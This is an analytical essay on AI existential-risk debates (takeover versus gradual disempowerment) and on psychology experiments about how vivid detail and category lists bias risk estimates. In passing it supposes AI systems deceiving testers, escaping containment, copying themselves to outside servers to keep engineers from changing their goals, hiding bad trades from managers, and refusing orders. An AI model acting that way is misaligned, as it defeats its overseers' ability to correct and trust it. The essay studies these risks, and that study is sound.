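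They also disagree about how much an AI's friendly behaviour reveals about its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares give it little weight because companies train their systems repeatedly until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss anyone's good behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for appearing generous. If training produces friendly talk whatever a system's goals are, that talk is weak evidence about those goals. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares need to say which observations would be more informative, or their caution about one kind of evidence becomes a way of ignoring all evidence.

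Yudkowsky and Soares argue that before a certain point, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone, and after it the system would succeed if it tried. They say engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it on the first attempt. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the divide will be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct problems.

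Evidence on this dispute can appear before any catastrophe. If Barnett and colleagues are right, a fault that developers correct in one system should stay corrected in more capable ones. If faults keep returning in forms that are harder to detect, that is evidence against their view. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is evidence for gradual correction, but it comes from systems that could not have overpowered anyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it too.

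*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) reconstructs a shorter version of the charge from the investor Marc Andreessen's appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Andreessen holds that existential risk arguments are religious speculation because they offer no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He adds that the arguments contradict themselves, since they describe a system clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a bug or a blindly followed rule to derail it.

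The alleged contradiction is separate from the question of whether the argument can be tested, because a contradiction would refute it by logic alone. It isn't clear that there is a contradiction, since a system can be very good at achieving a goal and still have the wrong goal. Truong and colleagues present Andreessen's argument alongside one of Yudkowsky's, in which the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or bypass security. Researchers can test for these abilities, although a system good at deception might hide them.

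Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes the numbers people attach to such claims. They grant that it may be too late to act once there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. But they argue that governments have to set priorities and don't, for example, worry much about an alien invasion. They think that putting a percentage on a speculation makes it look better founded than it is.

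Critics answer that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to justify confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. This is fair, though it doesn't help a government decide where to spend its money. The objection that the estimates are unreliable applies equally to takeover and structural risk, because neither has any past cases to draw on. A reader who rejects a 10% estimate for one on these grounds can't consistently accept a 10% estimate for the other.

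The latest version of a study by Truong and colleagues, which covers podcast episodes up to March 2026, provides some evidence on how much of the argument over existential risk is beyond testing. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, pair optimists with pessimists, and find where their reasoning first diverged. They analysed 7,477 conflicting pairs on existential risk. On average, about 40% of the root disagreements in a pair concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values. Only 19% concerned current or past facts, although such facts supplied 39% of the premises.

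By subtraction, only about 4% of the root disagreements are about definitions. If that is right, most of this debate is about how the world works, which evidence can in principle settle. For example, the study paired arguments that the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy had made in separate episodes, and one root question was whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares on the same question.

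Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check didn't cover how disagreements were sorted into types. Truong and colleagues also classed disputes about whether a method gives good grounds for belief as disputes about values. The study therefore can't show how often people accuse one another of being unfalsifiable. It also doesn't measure disputes about structural risk specifically, where definitions may well matter more.

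### What gradual disempowerment predicts

The fairest way to test structural risk claims is to examine their best-specified version, the argument for gradual disempowerment. According to this argument, people's influence depends on institutions needing their labour and thought. This implies predictions about what happens as AI replaces that labour, well before any catastrophe.

Some of these predictions don't distinguish the argument from its rivals, because critics who expect power to concentrate in a few people make them too. If AI does most of the work, both sides expect wages to shrink as a share of income and governments to depend less on taxing workers. They disagree about what happens to the people nominally in charge.

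| What to watch | If humans in general are losing influence | If power is concentrating in some humans |
|---|---|---|
| Income from AI | Owners receive it on paper but have less and less say in how companies earn or use it | Shareholders collect the profits and spend them as they like |
| Government | Leaders approve what AI systems propose and seldom manage to change it | A small group of leaders gets its way more often than before |
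| Culture | AI-made material changes what people want, including the rich | People with money choose the material they already prefer |
| Obvious harm | Attempts at correction fail, or competition soon undoes them | The people in charge correct whatever threatens them |

Critics point out that most shareholders today never meet the managers who run their companies, yet still get the profits. If AI systems replaced the managers, they argue, the same people would still own the companies and could have honest AI advisers to tell them what the companies were doing. One critic thinks this holds as long as AI systems don't lie outrageously to their makers, societies don't give AI systems strong property rights before trusting their goals, and no world war pushes every other concern aside. The critic agrees that if any of these conditions failed, it would be hard to restore.

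One of Kulveit's co-authors largely accepts the three conditions but can picture worlds in which humans are seriously disempowered even though none of the conditions fully breaks down. Much corporate harm involves no outright lies. A chief executive may notice that the company is doing something bad to keep up with its competitors, but closing one department will not stop them. The co-author expects the condition about AI rights to weaken first. The law might give AI systems no rights while companies and governments, under pressure to keep up, hand them more and more decisions. This prediction is useful because it identifies which condition to watch.

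Kulveit's own answer is that people who live on investments need a government that protects their property, so they would depend on the state more if wages disappeared. Someone who loses their savings today can keep working, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not recover. People can also keep formal control of a state while losing real power over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, as its predecessors have since about the 13th century. Medieval kings had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money, but today's King has practically no say in either.

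This example is good evidence that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but poor evidence that the power is lost peacefully. One critic objected that English kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI, which gave other monarchs good reason to yield peacefully. The AI equivalent looks more like a few violent takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere.

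Another objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment tacitly depend on misalignment. Critics doubt that all people could lose power at once if every AI system faithfully served some person. Kulveit answers that it depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants, he thinks disempowerment can happen with aligned systems, because a system may faithfully serve a ministry or a company without serving any particular human in it. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, disempowerment does require misalignment, almost by definition.

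Definitions can stretch on the takeover side as well. A critic who calls every bad outcome misalignment can count gradual disempowerment as misalignment, just as a believer in structural risk can count every takeover as structural. The more precise underlying disagreement is about whether leaders would keep control of the AI systems inside their institutions. Kulveit expects these systems to serve the institution rather than its leaders. His critics ask why those leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals.

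Existing statistics provide little evidence about who is right. National accounts record how income is divided between workers and owners, but both sides expect a similar trend in that division. The accounts don't record whether an owner or a minister who wanted to change course could have done so. A measure of disempowerment would need to track how often orders from people with formal authority took effect when they went against an AI-run institution's interests. If success rates stayed high after AI had taken over most of the work, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit's view.

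### Turning a vague claim into a test

A typical structural claim is that competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI until humans lose control. Stated this broadly, the claim seems to be confirmed by almost any news story about automation. A testable version needs an indicator, a threshold, a date and a result that would count against it. Bank lending is a convenient area for testing it, because banks make many similar decisions and record them.

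The indicator could be the share of loan decisions that an employee reviews with the power to reverse them. A fall in that share proves little by itself, since people sensibly stop checking a system that seldom makes mistakes. So the test should compare lenders whose AI systems make about equally many errors, according to outside auditors, but which face different amounts of competition. The claim then becomes:

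*Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, the share of loan decisions under human review will fall by at least 20 percentage points more among lenders with many competitors than among similar lenders with few.*

If the difference is less than 5 points, or if the sheltered lenders cut back more, the result counts against the claim. A difference of 5 to 20 points leaves the claim undecided. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the forecaster must choose them before seeing the data.

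Under Bayes' rule, evidence can change an estimate more when the prediction it tests is more precise. Suppose someone gives the argument for gradual disempowerment a 10% chance of being right. They learn that AI has harmed some institution somewhere, which they consider certain if the argument is right and 95% likely if it is wrong. Their estimate should rise only to about 10.5%. If they instead see a 20-point difference in lending, which they consider 60% likely if the argument is right and 20% likely if it is wrong, their estimate should rise from 10% to 25%. If they see a difference below 5 points, which they consider 10% likely if the argument is right and 40% likely if it is wrong, their estimate should fall from 10% to just under 3%.

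These probabilities are invented, and lending is a much narrower case than the end of human control. The lending test examines whether competition drives out human oversight, but not whether people could restore it later, which is where Kulveit and his critics disagree most. A follow-up could choose a market where a regulator has ordered lenders to bring back human review, and check three years later whether they still do it and whether the reviewers ever overrule the machine.

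## Experiments on vivid detail, imagination and blame

People can give a forecast the wrong weight because of how it is told, even if it has a threshold and a date. Psychologists test for this by giving people two descriptions that differ in one feature, such as an added detail or a motive, and comparing the probabilities they assign. The best-known experiments predate modern AI, but they vary features that takeover scenarios usually have.

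### Details that match a picture

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

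Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one. Yet 89% of students with no background in statistics ranked it as more probable, as did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses on probability. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by how well something matches a mental picture, which they call representativeness. Linda fits the usual picture of a feminist but not of a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match while reducing the probability. When they dropped the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. The error also doesn't appear when the details clash with each other. People thought a man was less likely to both be bored by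 music and play jazz as a hobby than to do either one.

A detail in a takeover story should therefore raise belief mainly among people who already imagine AI in a way that fits it. If a story says that a system deceived its testers, readers who imagine advanced AI as cunning may find takeover more likely, while those who think of AI as a tool may find the story more like science fiction. The Linda experiment gives no reason to expect that a vivid story will raise everyone's estimate of the chance of takeover.

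The main objection to the experiment is that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "believable" in ordinary speech. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were about mathematical probability. Participants reasonably assume that the experimenter included the description for a purpose, so they interpret the question in a way that makes it relevant.

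To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the German word. Fifteen of the 18 broke the rule. The students gave 39 explanations, of which only 7 were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Twelve of the fifteen who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation.

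They also replaced the word. Students read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and only 3 of 23 did in another. The error rate varies greatly with the form of the question:

| Form of the Linda question | Participants | Broke the rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
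| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Estimate the probability for Linda, drawn at random from 200 similar women | 24 | 67% | Hertwig and Gigerenzer |
| Rate both, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% | Tversky and Kahneman |
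| Rate both, after taking several statistics courses | 64 | 36% | Tversky and Kahneman |
| Estimate how many of 200 similar women fit each statement | 23 | 13% | Hertwig and Gigerenzer |

Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce errors. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students wrongly gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. They argued that counting makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

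Other researchers have had mixed results with frequency wording. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, it reduced the error rate from 73% to 23% in one set of experiments, but only from 85% to 81% in another. They attribute the discrepancy to differences in the questions, some of which mentioned frequencies but still asked for a probability. They also estimate that a little under half of the improvement on the Linda problem comes from asking people to estimate numbers rather than rank statements.

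The objection makes people look more reasonable but doesn't remove the problem for AI risk. A person who calls takeover "more likely" than structural catastrophe may mean that it makes a better story. A government that read the answer as a probability would spend money on the wrong risk. Frequency wording might help, for instance by asking in how many of 100 possible futures AI systems seize control. But it may help less than it does in questions about bank tellers, because nobody can count possible futures.

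People seem to make the error even when they know the subject. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising doctors short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average across the cases, 91% of the doctors' rankings put a combination such as shortness of breath with partial paralysis above the rare symptom alone. The doctors might have assumed that the single symptom was the patient's only one, but when asked afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had not. This makes that misreading unlikely, but the doctors were still ranking by "probability", so Hertwig and Gigerenzer's objection still applies.

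A bet on dice avoids the word altogether. The die had four green faces (G) and two red ones (R), and the experimenters would roll it 20 times. Students chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra green in front, so anyone who wins with the second would also have won with the first. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second, as did 62% of the students who only imagined the bet. The second sequence has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

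Hertwig and Gigerenzer relay an objection to this experiment too, that students may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order. On that reading the second option is better, with a chance of about 8% against 4% for the first. But the reading is strained, because the instructions refer to a sequence on successive rolls. And when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students the arguments for the first and second sequences, 76% recognised the correct argument.

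The dice experiment has no characters or plot, so if its result is a real error, it takes very little to produce one. Structural accounts could then benefit from the error as easily as takeover scenarios. For example, a reader who already believes that companies always put profit first may find a story of slow decline more convincing with each greedy executive the writer adds.

### Forecasts that come with a cause

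The closest experiment to a takeover scenario took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very large answers.)

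In a similar test, 245 students in Canada estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Those who read about a massive flood somewhere in North America put it at 2.2%, while those who read about a flood caused by an earthquake in California put it at 3.1%, even though the California flood is only one of the ways a North American flood could happen.

Like the second version of each question, *AI 2027* gives both an outcome and a route to it. Someone who reads it may well assign a higher probability to that route than another person assigns to "humans lose control of AI" with no explanation of how. The results from the analysts in Istanbul suggest that forecasting experience would do little to prevent this.

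It is less clear which estimate is wrong. Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about the suspension alone may have estimated too low because they didn't think of any way it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, concluding that people overestimate outcomes that come easily to mind, underestimate the others, or both. The effect was smaller when they asked about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with or without a dramatic rise in prices. They suspect that a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices even when nobody mentions them.

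A detail can therefore contain real information. Suppose a reader gives takeover a 5% chance and has never considered that an AI system might persuade officials to hand it control. They then read a story in which this happens, and give the new route a 2% chance. If it doesn't overlap with the routes they had already counted, they should raise their estimate for takeover to 7%, because they have learned of another way it could happen. They should give the story itself at most 2%, not 7%, because it describes only the new route.

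People are more likely to overestimate the probability of two details occurring together when one helps to explain the other. In one test, 115 students read about Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more likely that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In a second version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

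Accounts of structural risk also contain causal links. "Firms skip safety tests because their rivals do" links a cause to an effect, just as "the system escaped because the tests failed to detect its goals" does. So these results suggest that people will overrate whichever risk is presented with a causal story. This would lead them to overrate takeover relative to structural risk only to the extent that writers present takeover with a causal story more often.

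Vivid detail can raise the amount people will pay for insurance. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) studied how people value cover against different risks in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the results for business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, a second $13.90 for cover on both flights, and a third $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, even though the widest cover should be worth at least as much as the narrowest. In another test, participants offered more for a policy covering hospital treatment for "any disease or accident" than for one covering it "for any reason".

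The purchases were hypothetical, and the price people offer reflects their fear as well as how likely they think the event is. But fear also affects public budgets. Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more to prevent China from waging war with nanotechnology than to defend against nanotechnological attack from any source. He also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government guarded particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. The equivalent for AI would be paying for guards at one laboratory while neglecting backup systems that would help in either a takeover or a slow decline.

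In a 1989 paper quoted by Hertwig and Gigerenzer, Kanwisher made a similar charge against American security strategists. She argued that they had overemphasised extreme scenarios "at the expense of less flashy but more likely ones", and thought the conjunction fallacy might be partly responsible. Hertwig and Gigerenzer doubt that the laboratory results justify such worries, because the participants may not have been judging probability at all.

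Detail can also make people feel too safe. Yudkowsky warns about reassurances that depend on several things all going right. An AI company might promise that its tests will catch any deceptive system, that engineers will then switch it off, and that no rival will release a similar one. Because each part sounds sensible and the plan is easy to follow, listeners may trust it more than they should and lower their estimate of the chance of takeover.

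Yudkowsky also reports that people overestimate the probability that several likely events will all occur and underestimate the probability that at least one of several unlikely events will occur. Someone could therefore underrate structural risk because it can arise in many ways that are each unlikely, even if the takeover story they compare it with isn't vivid.

Attaching probabilities to those pathways could make the problem worse. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probabilities of the individual pathways to it. People seem to lower their overall estimate because the individual probabilities are small. A report that gives five routes to structural catastrophe a 3% chance each might leave its readers less worried than one with no figures. The same could happen with a list of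 takeover routes, so experts who try to be precise may lead readers to underestimate the risk, the opposite of the error in Istanbul.

### How easily people can imagine it

Some experiments isolate availability by using undramatic material. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they expected in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, but words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. When students had a minute to list examples, they listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter.

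A person estimating the probability of AI takeover may think of several films and news stories. Fewer examples may come to mind for "loss of human control by any route", even though that category includes every takeover. This would lead the person to underestimate the probability of the broad category, but not necessarily to overestimate the probability of takeover.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Earlier studies had found that people who explain how an event could happen come to expect it more, supposedly because they build causal connections. Carroll suspected that explaining the event had made it easier to imagine, and that this raised their expectations. In the first of two experiments, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming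 1976 American presidential election. Students were more likely to predict a candidate's victory if they had imagined it, even though imagining it gave them no new evidence about the voters.

Later experiments had similar results when people imagined committing a crime or winning a prize, and repeated imagining can strengthen the effect. People who write scenarios or take part in tabletop exercises spend weeks picturing one kind of future, which is a reason for caution about their estimates. *AI 2027* is one such scenario, but the caution applies equally to researchers who work on gradual disempowerment. If specialists do rate their own scenario as more likely, though, imagination may not be the reason. They may have chosen their subject because they already thought it the greater danger, or they may have learned something about it that others haven't.

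Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked some people to imagine catching a disease and others only to read a description of it. Compared with those who only read the description, people who imagined the disease thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture.

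This is the best experimental support for the claim that people give structural risk too little weight. If gradual disempowerment is hard to picture, asking people to imagine it could make them dismiss it. People who can't picture an economy that could run without them may take that as a sign that it won't happen.

However, the claim assumes that structural risk is harder to picture than takeover, and that depends on the writer's description. Christiano's example of police who reduce complaints by suppressing them is easy to imagine. Most people would find it harder to picture how a computer program gains control of an army. The experiment also concerned illnesses that people might catch themselves, and people may draw on different memories when they think about the future of a whole society.

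### Motives and culprits

A takeover scenario has a culprit with a reason to act. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of adding a reason. They told 171 students about Mr P., a meek and somewhat secretive businessman who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation, and asked them to rank four possible findings. One finding was that Mr P. had killed an employee, and half the students saw a version that added "to prevent him from talking to the police".

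Adding the motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only reduce the probability of the killing. Yet 50% of the students who read the motive thought the killing more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, another item on the list, compared with 23% when the list gave no motive. In Tversky and Kahneman's other problems of this type, a motive tended to make an act seem more likely if it explained the act, was fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people straight away.

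Takeover scenarios often contain motives of this kind. A reader who doubts that an AI system would copy itself to outside servers may find this more believable when told that the system does it to stop engineers from changing its goals. Structural accounts include motives too. For example, a firm may hand its decisions to AI for fear of falling behind. But most readers would think of that motive unprompted, so stating it may add less to the account's believability.

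The reader may also be learning something, as with the Polish invasion. Someone who assumed a computer program could have no reason to resist its engineers now knows of one, and should think resistance more likely in general. They would be wrong only if they rated copying for this reason as more likely than copying for any reason.

The experiment tests the effect of adding a motive when there is already a culprit. Mr P. is the killer in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether people overrate intended harm relative to unintended harm. Testing that would require keeping the loss the same and changing only whether someone intended it.

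For instance, two groups could read about a pension fund that lost $10 million. In one version, an AI trading system hid its bad trades from the managers. In the other, many funds used similar systems, which all sold at once. Both groups would then estimate how many of 1,000 similar funds will lose that much next year. A higher estimate from the first group would not by itself show bias, since a system that hides one loss may hide others. But if both groups had learned that each type of loss hit 3 in every 1,000 funds in each of the past ten years, they should give about the same estimate. If the first group's estimate was still much higher, the difference would probably be due to the story having a culprit.

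### A direct test on AI risk

None of these experiments asked about AI catastrophe, and their error rates don't transfer to it. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn against treating the results as an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. A direct test would have to vary the form of an AI risk account and measure the effect on people's estimates.

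Takeover scenarios usually combine a culprit with a sudden event, so comparing one with a typical structural account can't show which of the two matters. An experimenter could separate them with four stories of equal length and detail, all of which end in 2050 with people unable to overrule the AI systems that run their banks, power grids and ministries:

| | Within one week | Over twenty years |
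|---|---|---|
| **An AI system intends it** | One system disables its operators and seizes control | One system patiently makes itself indispensable and then refuses orders |
| **Nobody intends it** | Linked systems fail together, and people can't restart the old ones | Competition leads firms and governments to hand over decisions one by one |

Each participant would read one randomly chosen story, except those in a fifth group, who would read none. Before the stories, everyone would study the same summary of the ways people might lose control of AI, so that no story would introduce a cause the other groups had not heard of.

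The questions should be about the categories, not the stories. Participants would imagine 100 futures in which an AI catastrophe has happened, then estimate how many involved AI systems seizing control and how many involved structural causes. These shares are conditional on a catastrophe, and they can overlap because one future can involve both. Asking for numbers out of 100 would also make it harder for participants to read "likely" as "believable".

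If both stories with a culprit raised the share for takeover but the story about linked systems suddenly failing did not, blame would be the more likely explanation. If every story raised the share for its own category by the same amount, the form of the story would matter less than having a story at all. Participants should also say how easily they could picture what they read, since the effect of imagining an event seems to depend on this.

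If answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, such a study would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The group that reads no story is worth the extra participants because, without it, a gap between the takeover readers and the others could mean either that the takeover story raised estimates or that the other stories lowered them.

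## Experiments on how a risk is divided into categories

The way people divide the risk of an AI catastrophe among categories can depend on which categories they are given. One researcher might list takeover, misuse and structural risk. Another might keep takeover and misuse but replace "structural risk" with five narrower categories, such as an economy that no longer needs workers and a government that no longer needs taxpayers. If the five categories cover the same futures as "structural risk", the shares people give them should add up to the share they would give "structural risk". Experiments on other subjects suggest that they will often add up to more.

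### The car that won't start

Engineers study complicated systems with fault trees, diagrams that sort possible failures into branches. A fault tree has no plot or culprit, so researchers can use it to study the effect of categories separately from that of a good story. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people's estimates depend on the tree's structure, using trees with four to eight branches for a car failing to start.

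*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which college students estimated how many of every 100 failures of a car to start were due to each cause. One group of 93 saw the full tree of causes, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, mischief and "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. The researchers warned both groups that the list of named causes was probably incomplete.

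Cars still fail for the reasons left out of the short tree, so students who saw that tree should have put those failures under "all other problems". The table compares their answers with two calculations from the full-tree figures. One assumes that the missing causes' entire share moves to "all other problems", and the other assumes that the missing causes don't exist.

| Cause of the failure | Full tree | Short tree if the missing share moves to "other" | Short tree if the missing causes don't exist | Short tree, actual answers |
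|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 26% | 43% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 19% | 32% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39% | – | – | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 47% | 13% | 14% |

Only about 6 of the missing 39 percentage points moved to "all other problems", so the students answered almost as if starters and ignitions never failed. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They assigned 23% to "all other problems", which should have received 61%.

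A second study had similar results and also found that people who saw a short tree gave a lower total probability that a car would fail to start. Leaving structural causes off a list could therefore lower people's estimates of both the total risk from AI and the share due to structural causes.

The psychologists then tested professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6%. Sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave "all other problems" 22%, when it should have been 44%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The mechanics seem to have done a little better than that, since they moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved 16%. But the groups were small,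 so the difference could be due to chance.

These comparisons measure consistency between groups, not accuracy. Given the full tree, the students attributed 26% of failures to the battery and the mechanics attributed 41%, so a complete list does not guarantee a good estimate.

Fischhoff and colleagues also split one of the branches into two for some people. This made them think the faults it covered were more important, although the two new branches covered the same faults as the original.

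The division of AI risk into misuse and accidents, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised, is the obvious example of a short tree. If people had to divide AI risk among misuse, accidents and "other", they would probably put less under "other" than their own beliefs about structural risk imply. But the same effect would make takeover look less likely if a list named five structural pathways and left takeover under "other".

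Experts may be more likely to leave slow processes off their lists. Slovic and colleagues include slowness in detecting chronic, cumulative effects among the ways that experts overlook routes to disaster. For example, people had long recognised mining accidents as a danger of coal power, but scientists took much longer to discover how acid rain affects ecosystems. But Slovic and colleagues also give examples of sudden failures that experts missed, such as a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had kept their cables apart.

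### Why people overlook the missing causes

The students may simply not have thought of the missing causes. Someone who sees no ignition branch may never think of a faulty spark plug, which would be an effect of availability. The headings may also have been ambiguous, so that students thought of a missing cause but put it under a remaining branch. Or they may have found the tree credible and reasoned that anyone who drew it would have included every important cause, which would make their answers quite sensible.

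Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, and observed separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the validity of people's estimates. Ambiguity made the problem worse whenever a tree's designer could not remove it. People had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in "all other problems".

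Ambiguity is likely to be a bigger problem for AI catastrophes than for cars, because many takeovers would also count as structural. If the answers have to add up to 100%, people must put such a case in one category or split it between the two, and they may favour the category with the more concrete description.

The result about credibility may not apply to AI either. People have their own experience of cars, so they have little reason to defer to whoever drew the tree. They may well defer to a list of AI risks from a leading laboratory or research institute. If the researchers there know more than they do, deferring is reasonable, and a low estimate for "other" would not indicate bias.

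### Support theory

According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that hypothesis H is true, and not the alternative A, is then:

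P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s(H) and s(A) are the support for H and for A. The central assumption is that unpacking a general category, which means replacing it with a list of its specific members, usually increases its support. This happens because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases seem more important.

Suppose, for illustration, that "structural causes" has a support of 3 and "all other causes" has a support of 6. A person will judge the structural share to be 3/9, or 33%. If the researcher unpacks structural causes into three pathways with a support of 2 each, their total support is 6 and the share rises to 50%. If the researcher instead unpacks only the other causes, doubling their support to 12, the structural share falls to 20%. Unpacking both returns it to 33%.

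In one test, people gave a higher probability to someone dying of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to someone dying of "natural causes", though the two descriptions cover the same deaths. People may have taken the mention of heart disease and cancer as a hint that these causes were important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number, which was random and so couldn't be mistaken for a hint, and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, which is impossible because each couple has only one number of children.

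Tversky and Koehler found that when people choose between two possibilities, their probabilities add up to 100%. With more possibilities, the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole. A person could therefore look consistent when estimating the chances of takeover and no takeover, then give a total that is far too high when estimating five kinds of catastrophe separately. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities reduces this excess.

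The excess grows when the same evidence fits several possibilities. For example, news that AI agents are running a company almost unsupervised might seem to support every item on a list of five structural pathways. A reader who raises the probability of each item could count the same news five times.

However, a longer list of pathways does not always raise the overall estimate. Karmarkar and Kupor found that giving a small probability for each item can lower it, so support theory's predictions are more reliable for lists without these numbers.

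### Starting from an even split

The way a risk is divided into categories can affect probability estimates even when people remember every cause. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) propose that people start with an "ignorance prior", which gives every category the same probability, and then adjust towards their real beliefs, but not far enough. As a result, their answers depend on how many categories the researcher offers, a tendency called partition dependence.

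Fox and Clemen found in five studies that people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. Some of the studies asked about separate events and others about quantities on a continuous scale. They argue that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the researcher wants to hear can't fully explain the effect.

An even split doesn't fully explain the results either. In the car study, students with the short tree gave "all other problems" 14%. An even split among the four categories would have given it 25%, and the full-tree answers imply 47%. A compromise between those two figures could not be as low as 14%, so the students probably also forgot some of the other problems.

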